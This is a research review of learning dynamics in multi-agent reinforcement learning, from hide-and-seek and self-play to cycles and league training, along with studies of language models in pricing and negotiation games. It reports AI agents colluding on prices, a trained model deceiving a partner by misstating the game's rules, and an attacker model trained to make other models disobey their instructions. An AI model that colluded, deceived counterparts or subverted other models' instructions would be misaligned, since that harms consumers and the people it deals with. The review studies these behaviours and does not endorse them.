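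Two changes removed the plateaus. The first was to start the agents' estimates around 25, the value of earning 5 in every round forever, because agents try an overrated action often enough to correct its estimate. The second was to set the discount factor to 0. The estimate for cooperating then approaches only 3, so an agent whose estimate for defecting is 0 still defects about once in 21 rounds. Long-lasting cooperation in this model therefore comes from large differences between estimates, and the agents never learn that cooperating now makes a partner more cooperative later.

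### Larger groups and different partners

Cooperation could also collapse when agents change partners, but most of the evidence comes from comparing separate training runs with different groups. Few studies track agents that already cooperate as they meet new partners.

In the commons game, cooperation depends on the number of agents. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) found the best results with a single agent. With two to four, the agents still kept the apples growing in all five random seeds. In larger groups, each agent bore so little of the future loss that overharvesting was worthwhile, and the agents quickly ate all the apples.

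Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a similar limit in a farming game. A valuable crop competes with a useless weed, while a less valuable wild plant grows by itself. Over a million training episodes, groups of four learned to remove the weeds, water the ground and spread the crop's seeds. Groups of more than about five never took up farming, because agents could eat the crop without doing any of the work.

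Those large groups never developed cooperation, which is different from losing it. In another experiment, Hamon and colleagues let successful agents reproduce, with each new agent starting from a copy of its parent's policy. The group grew towards its limit of 32 agents and kept farming, so a large group can sustain the practice if newcomers arrive with the skill. Because these newcomers inherited their policies from existing members, the result doesn't show what would happen if unrelated agents joined.

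Farming also outlasted the conditions that produced it. Hamon and colleagues made the wild plant gradually scarcer until the agents took up farming, then made it plentiful again. The agents kept farming, a beneficial case of hysteresis.

The mixture of partners can matter as much as their number. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from their agents' training partners, the agents ended in mutual defection, but this too was a separate run, trained from scratch. A direct test would introduce unfamiliar partners to agents that already cooperate and track their behaviour as training continues.

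Crowding can defeat coordination even when no agent gains by exploiting the others. In the grids of Yamaguchi, each agent earned 1 for reaching a shared goal and paid 0.005 for every step. A test counted as a success only if all the agents arrived. Yamaguchi also calculated a stability index,

$$S = 1 - \frac{v}{v_{\max}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the agents' prediction errors in one condition and $v_{\max}$ is the largest variance in any condition. A prediction error is the difference between an estimate and the target it moves towards, so the index is high when learning is steady. (This $S$ is unrelated to the sustainability measure.)

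Yamaguchi trained agents for up to 1,500 episodes in each of 19 combinations of grid size and density, with 50 seeds per combination. On small, sparse grids, success and stability were high. In the fragile regime, the agents repeatedly lost and regained coordination. With 18 agents on a grid 24 squares wide, for example, their rate of reaching the goal together rose and fell during training. In the disordered regime, success was close to zero.

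Each point on the map summarises only the last quarter of training for one combination of settings, so the boundaries between these regimes mark changes across settings, not over training time.

The scoring method may exaggerate how steeply success falls as the grid becomes crowded. Suppose each agent reached the goal 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two agents would then both succeed in 98 per cent of tests, but all 256 agents, the number on the largest grid at a density of one quarter, would succeed in only 8 per cent. Yamaguchi also describes large, crowded grids as unstable, but the paper's appendix reports small variance in prediction errors there, which would give a high stability index under the paper's formula.

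The result also depends on a label in each learner's input. Yamaguchi calls the learners independent, but they all use one network and differ only by this label. Without the labels, success no longer varied with density and the regimes disappeared.

### Cooperation lost to the learning algorithm

Sharing a network among agents can itself contribute to a loss of cooperation. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, all 900 agents learned through a single network. As more exploration reduced cooperation, the network's internal representations of cooperative and selfish situations became harder to tell apart. Cooperation declined less when the agents were divided among ten separate networks. This comparison is also across settings, but it suggests that the decline came partly from how the agents learned, not only from the payoffs they faced.

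In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether cooperation lasts as training continues. They kept training agents that already cooperated, pausing learning at regular intervals to test them. They counted cooperation as lost only after five failed tests in a row, so that one bad result would not count as a collapse.

In Hao and colleagues' main game, two agents each produce one good more efficiently than the other, and both gain if they specialise and trade. Cooperation is worth keeping if the discount factor is at least $(T-R)/(T-P)$, where $R$ is the payoff for cooperating, $T$ is the payoff for a one-off betrayal and $P$ is the payoff after cooperation breaks down. The researchers multiplied every training reward by the same number. This number cancels out of the formula, so the agents' incentives stay the same, but larger rewards produce larger prediction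 errors, which can lead to larger updates to the network.

The network had shared layers that fed both the choice of actions and a critic, the part that predicts future reward. In one version, training the critic also changed the shared layers. In a second version, the critic learned but could not change them, and a third had no critic at all. The table shows how many of 60 runs lost cooperation:

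| Rewards multiplied by | Critic changes shared layers | Critic can't change them | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

When the critic could change the shared layers, half the runs lost cooperation even with the original rewards. At the highest multiple, cooperation lasted for an average of 43 per cent of the training period. The difference between the first two versions is strong evidence for the mechanism, because both started from the same cooperative agents and had the same critic.

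A second game, about maintaining a public resource, gave a similar result. At the highest multiple, 11 of 20 runs lost cooperation when the critic could change the shared layers, and none did in the other versions. The agents in this game had first learned to cooperate by imitating a scripted teacher.

The effect depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the network. The trading game originally used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, and the resource game used plain gradient descent. When Hao and colleagues swapped the optimisers, no run of the trading game lost cooperation. In the resource game at the highest multiple, all three versions failed, including the one without a critic. Interference from the critic is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a collapse.

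These results also do not show that cooperation vanished in a single step. Hao and colleagues scored each test as a pass or a fail, and in the resource game the agents' joint reward began to fall before they recorded a loss of cooperation. Some runs failed a test and then recovered. In the trading game, small changes to the network did not change the agents' preferred actions, so the parameters could move for some time towards values at which cooperation fails before any behavioural test detected it.

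## Do arms races in self-play advance by jumps?

Competition gives learning agents another reason to change strategy, because whenever one side improves, the other side's old behaviour stops working. In the classic example, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The agents went through as many as six strategies in turn.

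### Hide-and-seek

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical space with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and no agent gets a reward. After that, each hider gets a reward of 1 per step if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. Agents also get a penalty for going too far outside the play area, but they get no reward for using boxes or ramps.

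| Strategy | Team | What the agents do | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Flee and pursue | At the start |
| Fort building | Hiders | Lock boxes together, or against walls, as a shelter | After about 25 million games |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Climb a ramp to get into the shelter | About 75 million games later |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 10 million games later |
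| Box surfing | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | After 380 million games in all |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter | In response to surfing |

The rules stay fixed, but the value of each skill depends on what the opponents have already learned. While hiders are in the open, a seeker has little use for a ramp. Once the hiders stay inside a locked shelter, chasing earns the seekers nothing, and a seeker that happens to get over the wall starts earning 1 per step instead of −1. Likewise, locking the ramps wastes preparation time until the seekers have learned to use them. Baker and colleagues call this process an autocurriculum, a series of tasks that competing agents create for each other.

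The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing surprised them because it relies on a quirk of the simulation that lets an agent standing on a box grab the box and push itself along.

### How sudden were the changes?

Baker and colleagues watched the games and tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. When the hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked more boxes during preparation. When the seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more in the main part of the game. Box surfing increased box movement only slightly, so it would have been easy to miss from these statistics alone. The changes were also hard to see in the reward. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence against surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box.

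The stages look like steps partly because the time axis is so long. The standard run took 34 hours and 132 million games to reach ramp defence, though the rounded figures in the table add up to only 110 million, so the timing of each stage is approximate. At that pace, the 10 million games between ramp use and ramp defence took about two and a half hours. Each update of the network used data from at most about 2,700 games, so this interval should cover several thousand updates, enough for a gradual change. The published curves show each of the three runs separately, so averaging doesn't hide the speed of the changes, but the paper gives no figure for how long any change took.

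The evidence is stronger for long plateaus than for abrupt jumps. After the hiders learned to defend against ramps, about 270 million games passed before the seekers learned to surf on boxes. Someone who stopped the run halfway through that period would have concluded that the arms race was over.

Training settings affected how far the agents progressed. Halving the batch size from 64,000 to 32,000 hardly changed the number of games they needed to reach ramp defence, but runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never reached it. When the critic was given only what the agents could see, instead of the whole scene, the agents got no further than ramp use within the same computing budget. The variety of the environment also affected their progress. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, the agents reached four stages, and when each team also had only one agent, they reached two.

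### Starting with general knowledge

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with an agent based on a pretrained model, GPT-6 Astra, whose weights were left unchanged. One hider prepares the scene, and then one seeker takes over. The agents see only computer-generated first-person images and act by writing short programs. After each round of five games, the agent in each role reviews what happened and adds short written lessons to a playbook for the next round. In the recorded run, hiders built a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers crossed a wall with a ramp by round 10 (at most 50 games).

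Chi and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct comparison of efficiency. The 2019 agents began with random weights and had to learn that a box can block a doorway, although they received the exact positions of the objects they could see. The pretrained agent had already learned what barriers and ramps are for, and mainly had to learn to handle them using images alone. It may even have learned the strategies in pretraining, since descriptions of the 2019 study are easy to find online.

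The explanation for why strategies appear in a fixed order is also weaker if agents start with general knowledge. Agents that learn from scratch have no reason to use ramps until their opponents build shelters. An agent that already understands ramps may start using them after shelters appear just because climbing is harder to carry out. A single run can't show whether the order comes from the opponents' behaviour or from the difficulty of the actions.

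Written notes make sudden change more likely, because one new lesson can alter the whole plan for the next round. The agent's weights stay the same, so a checkpoint has to include its playbook. The notes may help researchers find the cause of a change, which is much harder to find in millions of network parameters.

Scoring can create jumps here too. In another test by Chi and colleagues, an agent drove a loader in a quarry and scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 points in four successive rounds. The three jobs, done in order, are worth 30, 35 and 25 points, plus a small bonus for speed, so partial progress on a job earns nothing. Each round was also a single attempt. Chi and colleagues measured a different task, in which two agents drove their cars past each other on a narrow bridge, by time, and the results were 71, 68, 45 and 41 seconds.

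### When self-play goes in circles

Self-play doesn't always lead to steady improvement, though the six strategies seem to show it. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play relies on transitivity, the assumption that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. This assumption fails in games such as rock-paper-scissors, poker and the video game StarCraft.

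Suppose a developer saves three checkpoints, A, B and C, in that order. B beats A 70 per cent of the time, and C beats B 70 per cent of the time, but C loses to A 70 per cent of the time. The full table of win rates is:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| **B** | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| **C** | 30% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

No checkpoint in the table is better than the others overall, but a developer who tests each checkpoint only against the previous one sees two win rates of 70 per cent and concludes that the agent is improving steadily.

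A single rating can't represent this circle. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A win rate of 70 per cent corresponds to a lead of 147 points. If A starts at 0 and the developer uses only matches between neighbours, B gets 147 and C gets 294. These ratings predict that C beats A 84 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 30 per cent. If the developer instead fits the ratings to all three pairings, every checkpoint gets the same rating, which wrongly predicts that every match is even. If training next returns to exactly A's strategy, the new checkpoint beats C 70 per cent of the time. The first method gives it a rating of 442, although it plays no better than A, which is rated 0.

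Cycles occur in self-play training. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) tested agents that always trained against their latest version in a repeated form of rock-paper-scissors. Nearly every checkpoint alternated between beating and losing to earlier and later checkpoints.

### Measuring progress against ancestors

Researchers met this problem decades ago in competitive coevolution, which improves two populations by selecting the individuals in each that do best against the other. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predator robots that chased prey robots. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes how they used a "master tournament" to test the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all generations.

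Counting wins in such a tournament can still mislead. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy that defeats 499 of 500 opponents and so ranks above one that defeats 498, even if the second beats the first. The paper instead uses a "dominance tournament", which keeps a list of champions and adds a strategy only if it beats every champion already there. In the example above, B would join A on the list, but C would not because it loses to A. This method also needs far fewer matches than a full table, which takes 190 pairings for 20 checkpoints and almost 5,000 for 100.

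Arms races can produce lasting progress. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), predator and prey robots evolved for 150,000 generations, and the researchers tested every 10,000th generation against earlier and later opponents. The robots generally did better against opponents from earlier generations than against current ones. Later generations also generally did better than earlier ones against future opponents, which neither could have adapted to.

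A full table can also help to locate a jump. If agents learn a decisive new strategy between two checkpoints, every checkpoint after the jump should beat every checkpoint before it by a wide margin, which creates a visible boundary in the table. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, found such a boundary at about three million training steps. But the training method changed at the same point, when the agent began to face a wider range of opponents instead of only recent ones. The boundary is therefore better evidence for the effect of the new opponents than for a spontaneous change. Even after the boundary, later checkpoints did not always beat earlier ones.

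### League training

Past opponents can be used in training as well as in testing. OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 played 80 per cent of their games against the latest version and 20 per cent against older ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that this guards against "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because beating its previous version takes only a narrow set of strategies.

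A more thorough method, fictitious self-play, draws opponents equally from all past versions. It avoids cycles but, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out, can waste many games on opponents that are much too weak. Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses past version $i$ with probability

$$\frac{f(p_i)}{\sum_j f(p_j)}$$

where $p_i$ is the agent's chance of beating that version and $f$ sets how much weight each opponent gets. With $f(p) = 1-p$, an agent that beats three old versions 90, 70 and 30 per cent of the time plays them in 9, 27 and 64 per cent of its games, so it practises most against the opponent it usually loses to.

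Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared these methods on a simplified version of their StarCraft task. To measure forgetting, they took the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training:

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
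|---|---|---|
| The latest version | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half the first method, half the third | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play and the mixed method differed by only 21 Elo points, but the plain self-play agent on average lost more games than it won against at least one of its earlier versions. Training only against earlier versions prevented much of this forgetting but produced a far weaker agent.

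For the full game, Vinyals and colleagues trained a league of agents. Three main agents learned to beat the whole league. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The league regularly added frozen copies of its members, almost 900 over 44 days. DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a human player improve by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat every opponent. In the simplified task, adding the two kinds of exploiter one at a time raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693 and then to 1,824.

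The final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. Vinyals and colleagues ran a tournament among all the frozen copies and found that the main agents had improved steadily, with no sign of cycling. Over the same period, the mix of units the agents built kept changing. An arms race can therefore go through many strategies without visible jumps in overall strength.

### Self-play with language models

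The closest parallel to hide-and-seek among language models comes from OpenAI's security training. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to make other models disobey their instructions while those models learned to resist. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defenders learned to counter its current approach, then recovered as it found another. Simple approaches appeared early in training and more complex ones only later.

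Wallace and colleagues tested attacker checkpoints against earlier and later defenders, because the attacker's success rate alone would not show whether the two models were improving or cycling through the same strategies. Later attackers were almost always better against all of the defenders. This is good evidence of progress, though it doesn't show how quickly each new approach took over. In preliminary runs with only one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of approaches, and training against many defenders made their approaches more varied.

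Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. At steps 16, 128 and 384, their model won 52.3, 51.7 and 50.9 per cent of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. They take this as a sign that the games stayed challenging as the model improved. But a model that had stopped improving, or was slowly cycling through strategies, could produce similar figures. The model also did better on separate reasoning tests, which shows that it learned something useful, but not that its later checkpoints would beat all the earlier ones.

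The same study reports a more dramatic change, "thinking collapse", in which the reasoning the model wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Its scores on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent. The paper places the collapse within the first 100 updates in one passage and after 200 steps in another, in a 400-step run. Liu and colleagues prevented it by measuring each reward against the average for that game and player role. The rules of the games stayed the same, so the cause lay in the learning algorithm, as in the runs where Hao and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating.

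Cycles also appear when a language model rewrites programs while its own weights stay fixed. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a model evolve programs that fight for control of a simulated computer, with a new champion in each round. They found 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three champions beats one of the others, when new programs had to fight as many as ten past champions instead of only the latest. The programs also became better at fighting unfamiliar opponents, but only gradually.

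In another kind of self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver learns to answer them. *R-Diverse* (2026) notes that such training can collapse after early gains, and attributes this to methods that require variety only within the current batch of problems. The proposer can then return to the same kinds of problem in later rounds. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. Entropy fell during training at a rate that depended on the model's size and the set-up, and it stayed higher when the proposer didn't learn.

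*Survive or Collapse* (2026) attributes the stability of this training mainly to the filter that decides which problems the solver trains on. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, training collapsed faster with a proposer that knew the correct answers than with one that didn't. The paper also reports a two-stage phase transition as the filter's setting, $\varepsilon$, increases. Measures taken during training break down at low values of $\varepsilon$, while accuracy on separate test problems holds up until $\varepsilon$ is much higher. Because this transition is across settings, it doesn't show how suddenly any one run collapses.

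## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning show such shifts?

A language model can change how it treats other agents without any training. For example, a model that sets prices receives the market's history in its prompt, so it can switch strategy during a conversation while its weights, the parameters that training adjusts, stay fixed. Its behaviour can also change between conversations if a developer rewrites the prompt. Multi-agent training in the strict sense happens only when reinforcement learning changes the weights while the model plays with or against other agents, and there is less evidence on this case than on the other two.

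### Prompted models

Much of the evidence on collusion comes from prompted models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a repeated market. When two agents were both prompted to have a long time horizon, prices ended 22 per cent above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one agent had a short horizon, and to about zero when both did. Among agents with long horizons, the markup was 36 per cent with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. These results come from separate conversations among models whose weights never changed, although the drop between three and four sellers resembles a phase transition with the number of agents as the control parameter.

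Small changes in prompt wording can also affect behaviour. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated an experiment in which Sara Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents charge more than the competitive price. Both prompts set long-run profit as the goal, but one includes a warning against undermining profitability and the other a note that a lower price can sell more. With DeepSeek-V3.1, 76 per cent of runs under the first prompt ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 per cent under the second.

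Prompted models can also react quickly. When Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, changed the opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models responded within a few rounds. A fixed policy can do this, just as Pavlov switches to defection after one betrayal, so a sudden change within a conversation is little evidence of how behaviour changes during training.

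Prompted behaviour provides the baseline for any claim about the effects of training. *Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of agents that bid for work, found a deception rate above 84 per cent before any self-improvement. If a trained agent deceives its partners, training may only have preserved or strengthened what the model already did.

### Rewritten prompts

Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, kept the weights fixed and improved the instructions. Two sellers shared one set of strategic advice, and after each round of simulated markets another language model read the records and revised it. Over three rounds of revision, the sellers' total profit did not change significantly, but each seller's own profit moved closer to its monopoly level ($p = 0.03$ for the last round compared with the first). The revised advice was to maintain stable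 price differences between the sellers and avoid ties.

This is only modest evidence for better coordination, because Tian made several comparisons and the sellers already charged more than the competitive price before any revision. The sellers' shared advice is like the shared table in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, because one revision changes both sellers at once and neither has to raise its price alone. A rewritten prompt could therefore cause an abrupt change, but four measurement points are too few to distinguish a jump from steady improvement.

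### An audit for enforcement

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) developed an audit that tests whether a seller would punish a price cut. They used it on Q-learners, prompted language models and language models trained by reinforcement learning.

The agents play in two markets. One is the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, with a cost of 1 per unit, a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93. The other is the Kyle market, a standard model of trading on private information. Each trader learns an asset's true value and places an order. Other people trade at random, and a market maker who sees only the total sets the price. Large orders move the price against the traders, so two traders earn more if both place smaller orders. If they act as a cartel, they earn 9/8 of the competitive profit.

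The main part of the audit is a paired version of the forced-deviation test. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81. Tran and Yu copy the market, including the agents' histories and the random seeds behind their answers. In the copy, they make one seller cut its price by 10 per cent, to 1.63, for one period. If the other seller then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, which is a response of 1 per unit.

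To avoid the flaw that Arslan and colleagues identified in the usual test, Tran and Yu calculate how much a seller that cares only about current profit would lower its price in response to a rival's cut. Such a seller would lower it by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of the cut, or 5 to 8 cents here. They count a response as enforcement only if it exceeds this benchmark and the cut doesn't pay.

The audit's other three parts guard against misreading the results:

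- Placebos are agents that can't collude, such as a lone trader or a seller that ignores the future.
- Scale sweeps change a unit, for example by multiplying every price by ten. A real equilibrium keeps its position between the competitive and the cartel outcome, whereas a fixed rule about numbers usually doesn't.
- Positive controls are agents known to punish, which the audit has to detect.

Of the nine prompted pricing models in the audit, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts. Other models wrote about price wars but never started one. GPT-5.2 matched a 10 per cent cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, where prices settled after about 8 and 28 of the 100 periods. Tran and Yu then restored one of these two sessions and changed the stated goal to current profit only. The model still had its written plan to match price cuts, but it now lowered its price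 by only 0.40 for each unit of a rival's cut, about as much as a seller with no interest in punishment would.

### How GRPO trains a model

Tran and Yu mainly trained Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model plays a group of eight sessions that share the same random events, and each session lasts 16 periods. GRPO then compares the sessions. The credit for the model's answer in period $t$ of session $k$ is

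$$A_t^{(k)} = \frac{G_t^{(k)}-\bar{G}_t}{s}, \qquad G_t^{(k)} = \sum_{j\ge 0}\gamma^j\,\pi_{t+j}^{(k)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's profit, $G$ is its discounted profit from that period onwards, $\bar{G}_t$ is the group's average and $s$ is a scaling factor. Training makes answers with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. With a discount factor of 0, the credit ignores how the rival reacts later, so training can't reward punishment for deterring future cuts. Tran and Yu used this setting as a placebo and 0.9 in their main runs.

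GRPO can reinforce only what the model tries. If all eight sessions receive the same reward, each gets zero credit and rewards stop changing the model, even if a better strategy exists.

### Self-play and the fixed markup

Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged about 7.40 on average, far above the monopoly price. This was not collusion, because hardly anyone bought at that price and each seller earned 13 per cent of the competitive profit. The model also ignored its rival's price. It looked restrained only because it was bad at the task, like the harvesting agents that were too clumsy to take the apples.

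In self-play, the price fell to about the competitive level within 50 iterations. The trained model then charged 1.50, its cost plus 0.50, in all but 2 of 8,000 decisions. It didn't respond to a 10 per cent cut. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, the model still added 0.50 to its cost, although the competitive markup was now 4.73, so it had learned a fixed markup that worked in training rather than how to compete.

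Self-play in the trading market produced an equally rigid habit. The model learned to place orders exactly equal to the asset's value, and did the same when it traded alone. When there was a lot of random trading, these orders were slightly smaller than a cartel member's would be, and profits were as high as a cartel's. In a separate run with half as much random trading, the model learned the same habit, but there it meant trading far more aggressively than competition would require. Judged only by outcomes, the same habit would look like collusion in the first market and fierce competition in the second.

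### Equal profits with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu also trained the model against two scripted rivals. One plays tit-for-tat, copying the model's last price. The other, which they call the cheater, charges the monopoly price but undercuts it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half the periods. The cheater stops undercutting, for ten periods, only if the model responds to a cut with a price war, meaning a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the cheater's price.

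After training, each model played against a copy of itself. The first seed of each kind gave these results, with gains in units of one period's competitive profit:

| | Trained against tit-for-tat | Trained against the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profit relative to competition | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Response to a 10% cut, per unit | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain from making the cut | +0.39 | −0.18 |

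The model trained against tit-for-tat learned not to undercut, but its rival never cut prices first, so training did not reward it for learning a response. The model trained against the cheater learned to copy the latest price. When two copies of this model play each other, copying punishes undercutting, even though training rewarded it only for profiting from the cheater.

The punishment for cutting prices is weak. A seller that cuts its price by 10 per cent gains 0.395 at first, then loses 0.434 in the next period, when the copies have swapped prices. If they keep swapping, the cut is unprofitable only if $0.434\gamma > 0.395$, which requires a discount factor above 0.91. Cuts of up to 5 per cent are profitable even though the rival matches them, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price.

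Training against the cheater also gave inconsistent results. Of nine seeds, four enforced high prices, two of them narrowly. Three kept prices high, but a 10 per cent cut was still profitable. In the other two, the copies often or always drove each other's prices down to cost or below, though one of these models had behaved much like the others in training. By contrast, all three seeds trained against tit-for-tat kept prices high without punishing cuts.

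Enforcement can change while prices and profits stay the same, so a developer who monitors only those could miss it. Tran and Yu gave the first cheater-trained model another 50 iterations of self-play. It still charged 2.00. Every session in a group earned the same, so rewards had no effect on the weights, and only a small bonus for varied answers was still changing them. Afterwards the copies still matched a price cut at once, but the lower prices no longer lasted, and a 10 per cent cut now gained 0.08 instead of losing money.

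### How abrupt were the changes?

Each iteration made one update to the weights, usually after 512 periods of play, and the main pricing runs lasted 150 or 200 iterations. The reported timings are:

| Training partner | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | Price fell to about the competitive level | Within 50 iterations |
| Tit-for-tat | Model learned to keep its price high | Almost complete by iteration 25 |
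| Cheater that undercuts more often | Model gave up high prices | By about iteration 20 |
| Cheater, with price wars forced | Model began to start price wars itself | Rare for 70 to 90 iterations, then common |

The first three changes are quick in absolute terms, but they take up to a third of the run and come at its beginning, with no long period of stable behaviour before them. They look more like an untrained model finding a workable price than a phase transition during training.

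The price wars come closest to a long plateau followed by a shift. Waging them would have earned about 5 per cent more over a session than matching the cheater's cuts, yet no language model learned to do so unaided. In each of the nine seeds, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cut. Tran and Yu therefore replaced one answer in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen that answer itself. Price wars made up less than 8 per cent of the model's own answers for the first 70 to 90 iterations, but between 30 and 58 per cent by the last ten, depending on the seed.

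A simple model shows why a change like this can start slowly. Suppose the policy starts a price war with probability $p$ and otherwise matches the cut, and that the war is worth $A$ more. Gradient-based training then changes $p$ at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta A\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because a rare answer seldom receives credit, and the other because a given change in the network has less effect on a very unlikely answer. Growth is about 640 times faster at $p = 0.5$ than at $p = 0.01$. Forcing price wars in a tenth of the answers makes growth about 90 times faster when $p$ is 0.1 per cent, but $p$ still has to climb from a very low level. Real training rescales the credits and involves many possible prices, so this explains the shape of the curve, not its timing.

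Other runs support this account. When Tran and Yu forced the price wars but left them out of the updates, the model didn't learn them. They also tried forcing random prices, about two in five of which were low enough to count as price wars. The model then learned to start price wars with two of three seeds, but only from about iteration 160. Q-learners, which explore every price, learned to wage price wars in 49 of 50 runs when they had about 30 times as much experience as the language model, but in only one of 50 when they had roughly the same amount.

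It is unclear how fast the shift was. The curves are averages over five iterations, and the reported figures are consistent with a shift lasting anywhere from a few iterations to about a hundred. Tran and Yu also ran the full audit mostly on finished models, so the training curves show prices and responses to the cheater, but not when enforcement between copies first appeared.

### Negotiation and other social dilemmas

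Other studies find that ordinary reinforcement learning makes language models more selfish. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several models by self-play with GRPO in three games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B, every model started partly cooperative and drifted towards defection.

Their game Trust-and-Split adds conversation. Two agents divide ten coins after each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both are honest and the winner takes every coin, each averages 50 per round. The trained agents told each other the truth about their hands, but both then asked for all ten coins, so each got five and averaged 27.5.

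In this game and a similar one without messages, Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy play would give before collapsing back to it. Llama and Gemma models went straight to greedy play. The Qwen models' collapse resembles a loss of cooperation during training, but Piche and colleagues don't quantify how long it took.

Training against a fixed partner led to deception. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters played Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. It did badly at first, then began to exploit its partner after about 50 training steps. One method was to misstate the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. Against GPT-5 nano, exploitation began after about 150 steps, in a single run. These step counts mark when a gap in rewards opened, but they don't indicate a jump because the gap then kept widening.

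Piche and colleagues obtained cooperation with Advantage Alignment, which changes the credit that an agent receives. If $A_t^1$ is the agent's ordinary credit and $A_t^2$ is its partner's, the new credit is

$$A_t^1+\beta\gamma A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has done well in recent turns, the sum is positive and training favours actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, training favours actions that hurt the partner. The result is a form of reciprocity, and agents trained against these models learned to cooperate instead of exploiting them. It didn't always work, since two of eight seeds ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three seeds broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. That was a failure of the learning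 process, like the "thinking collapse" that Liu and colleagues saw, and not a new social strategy.

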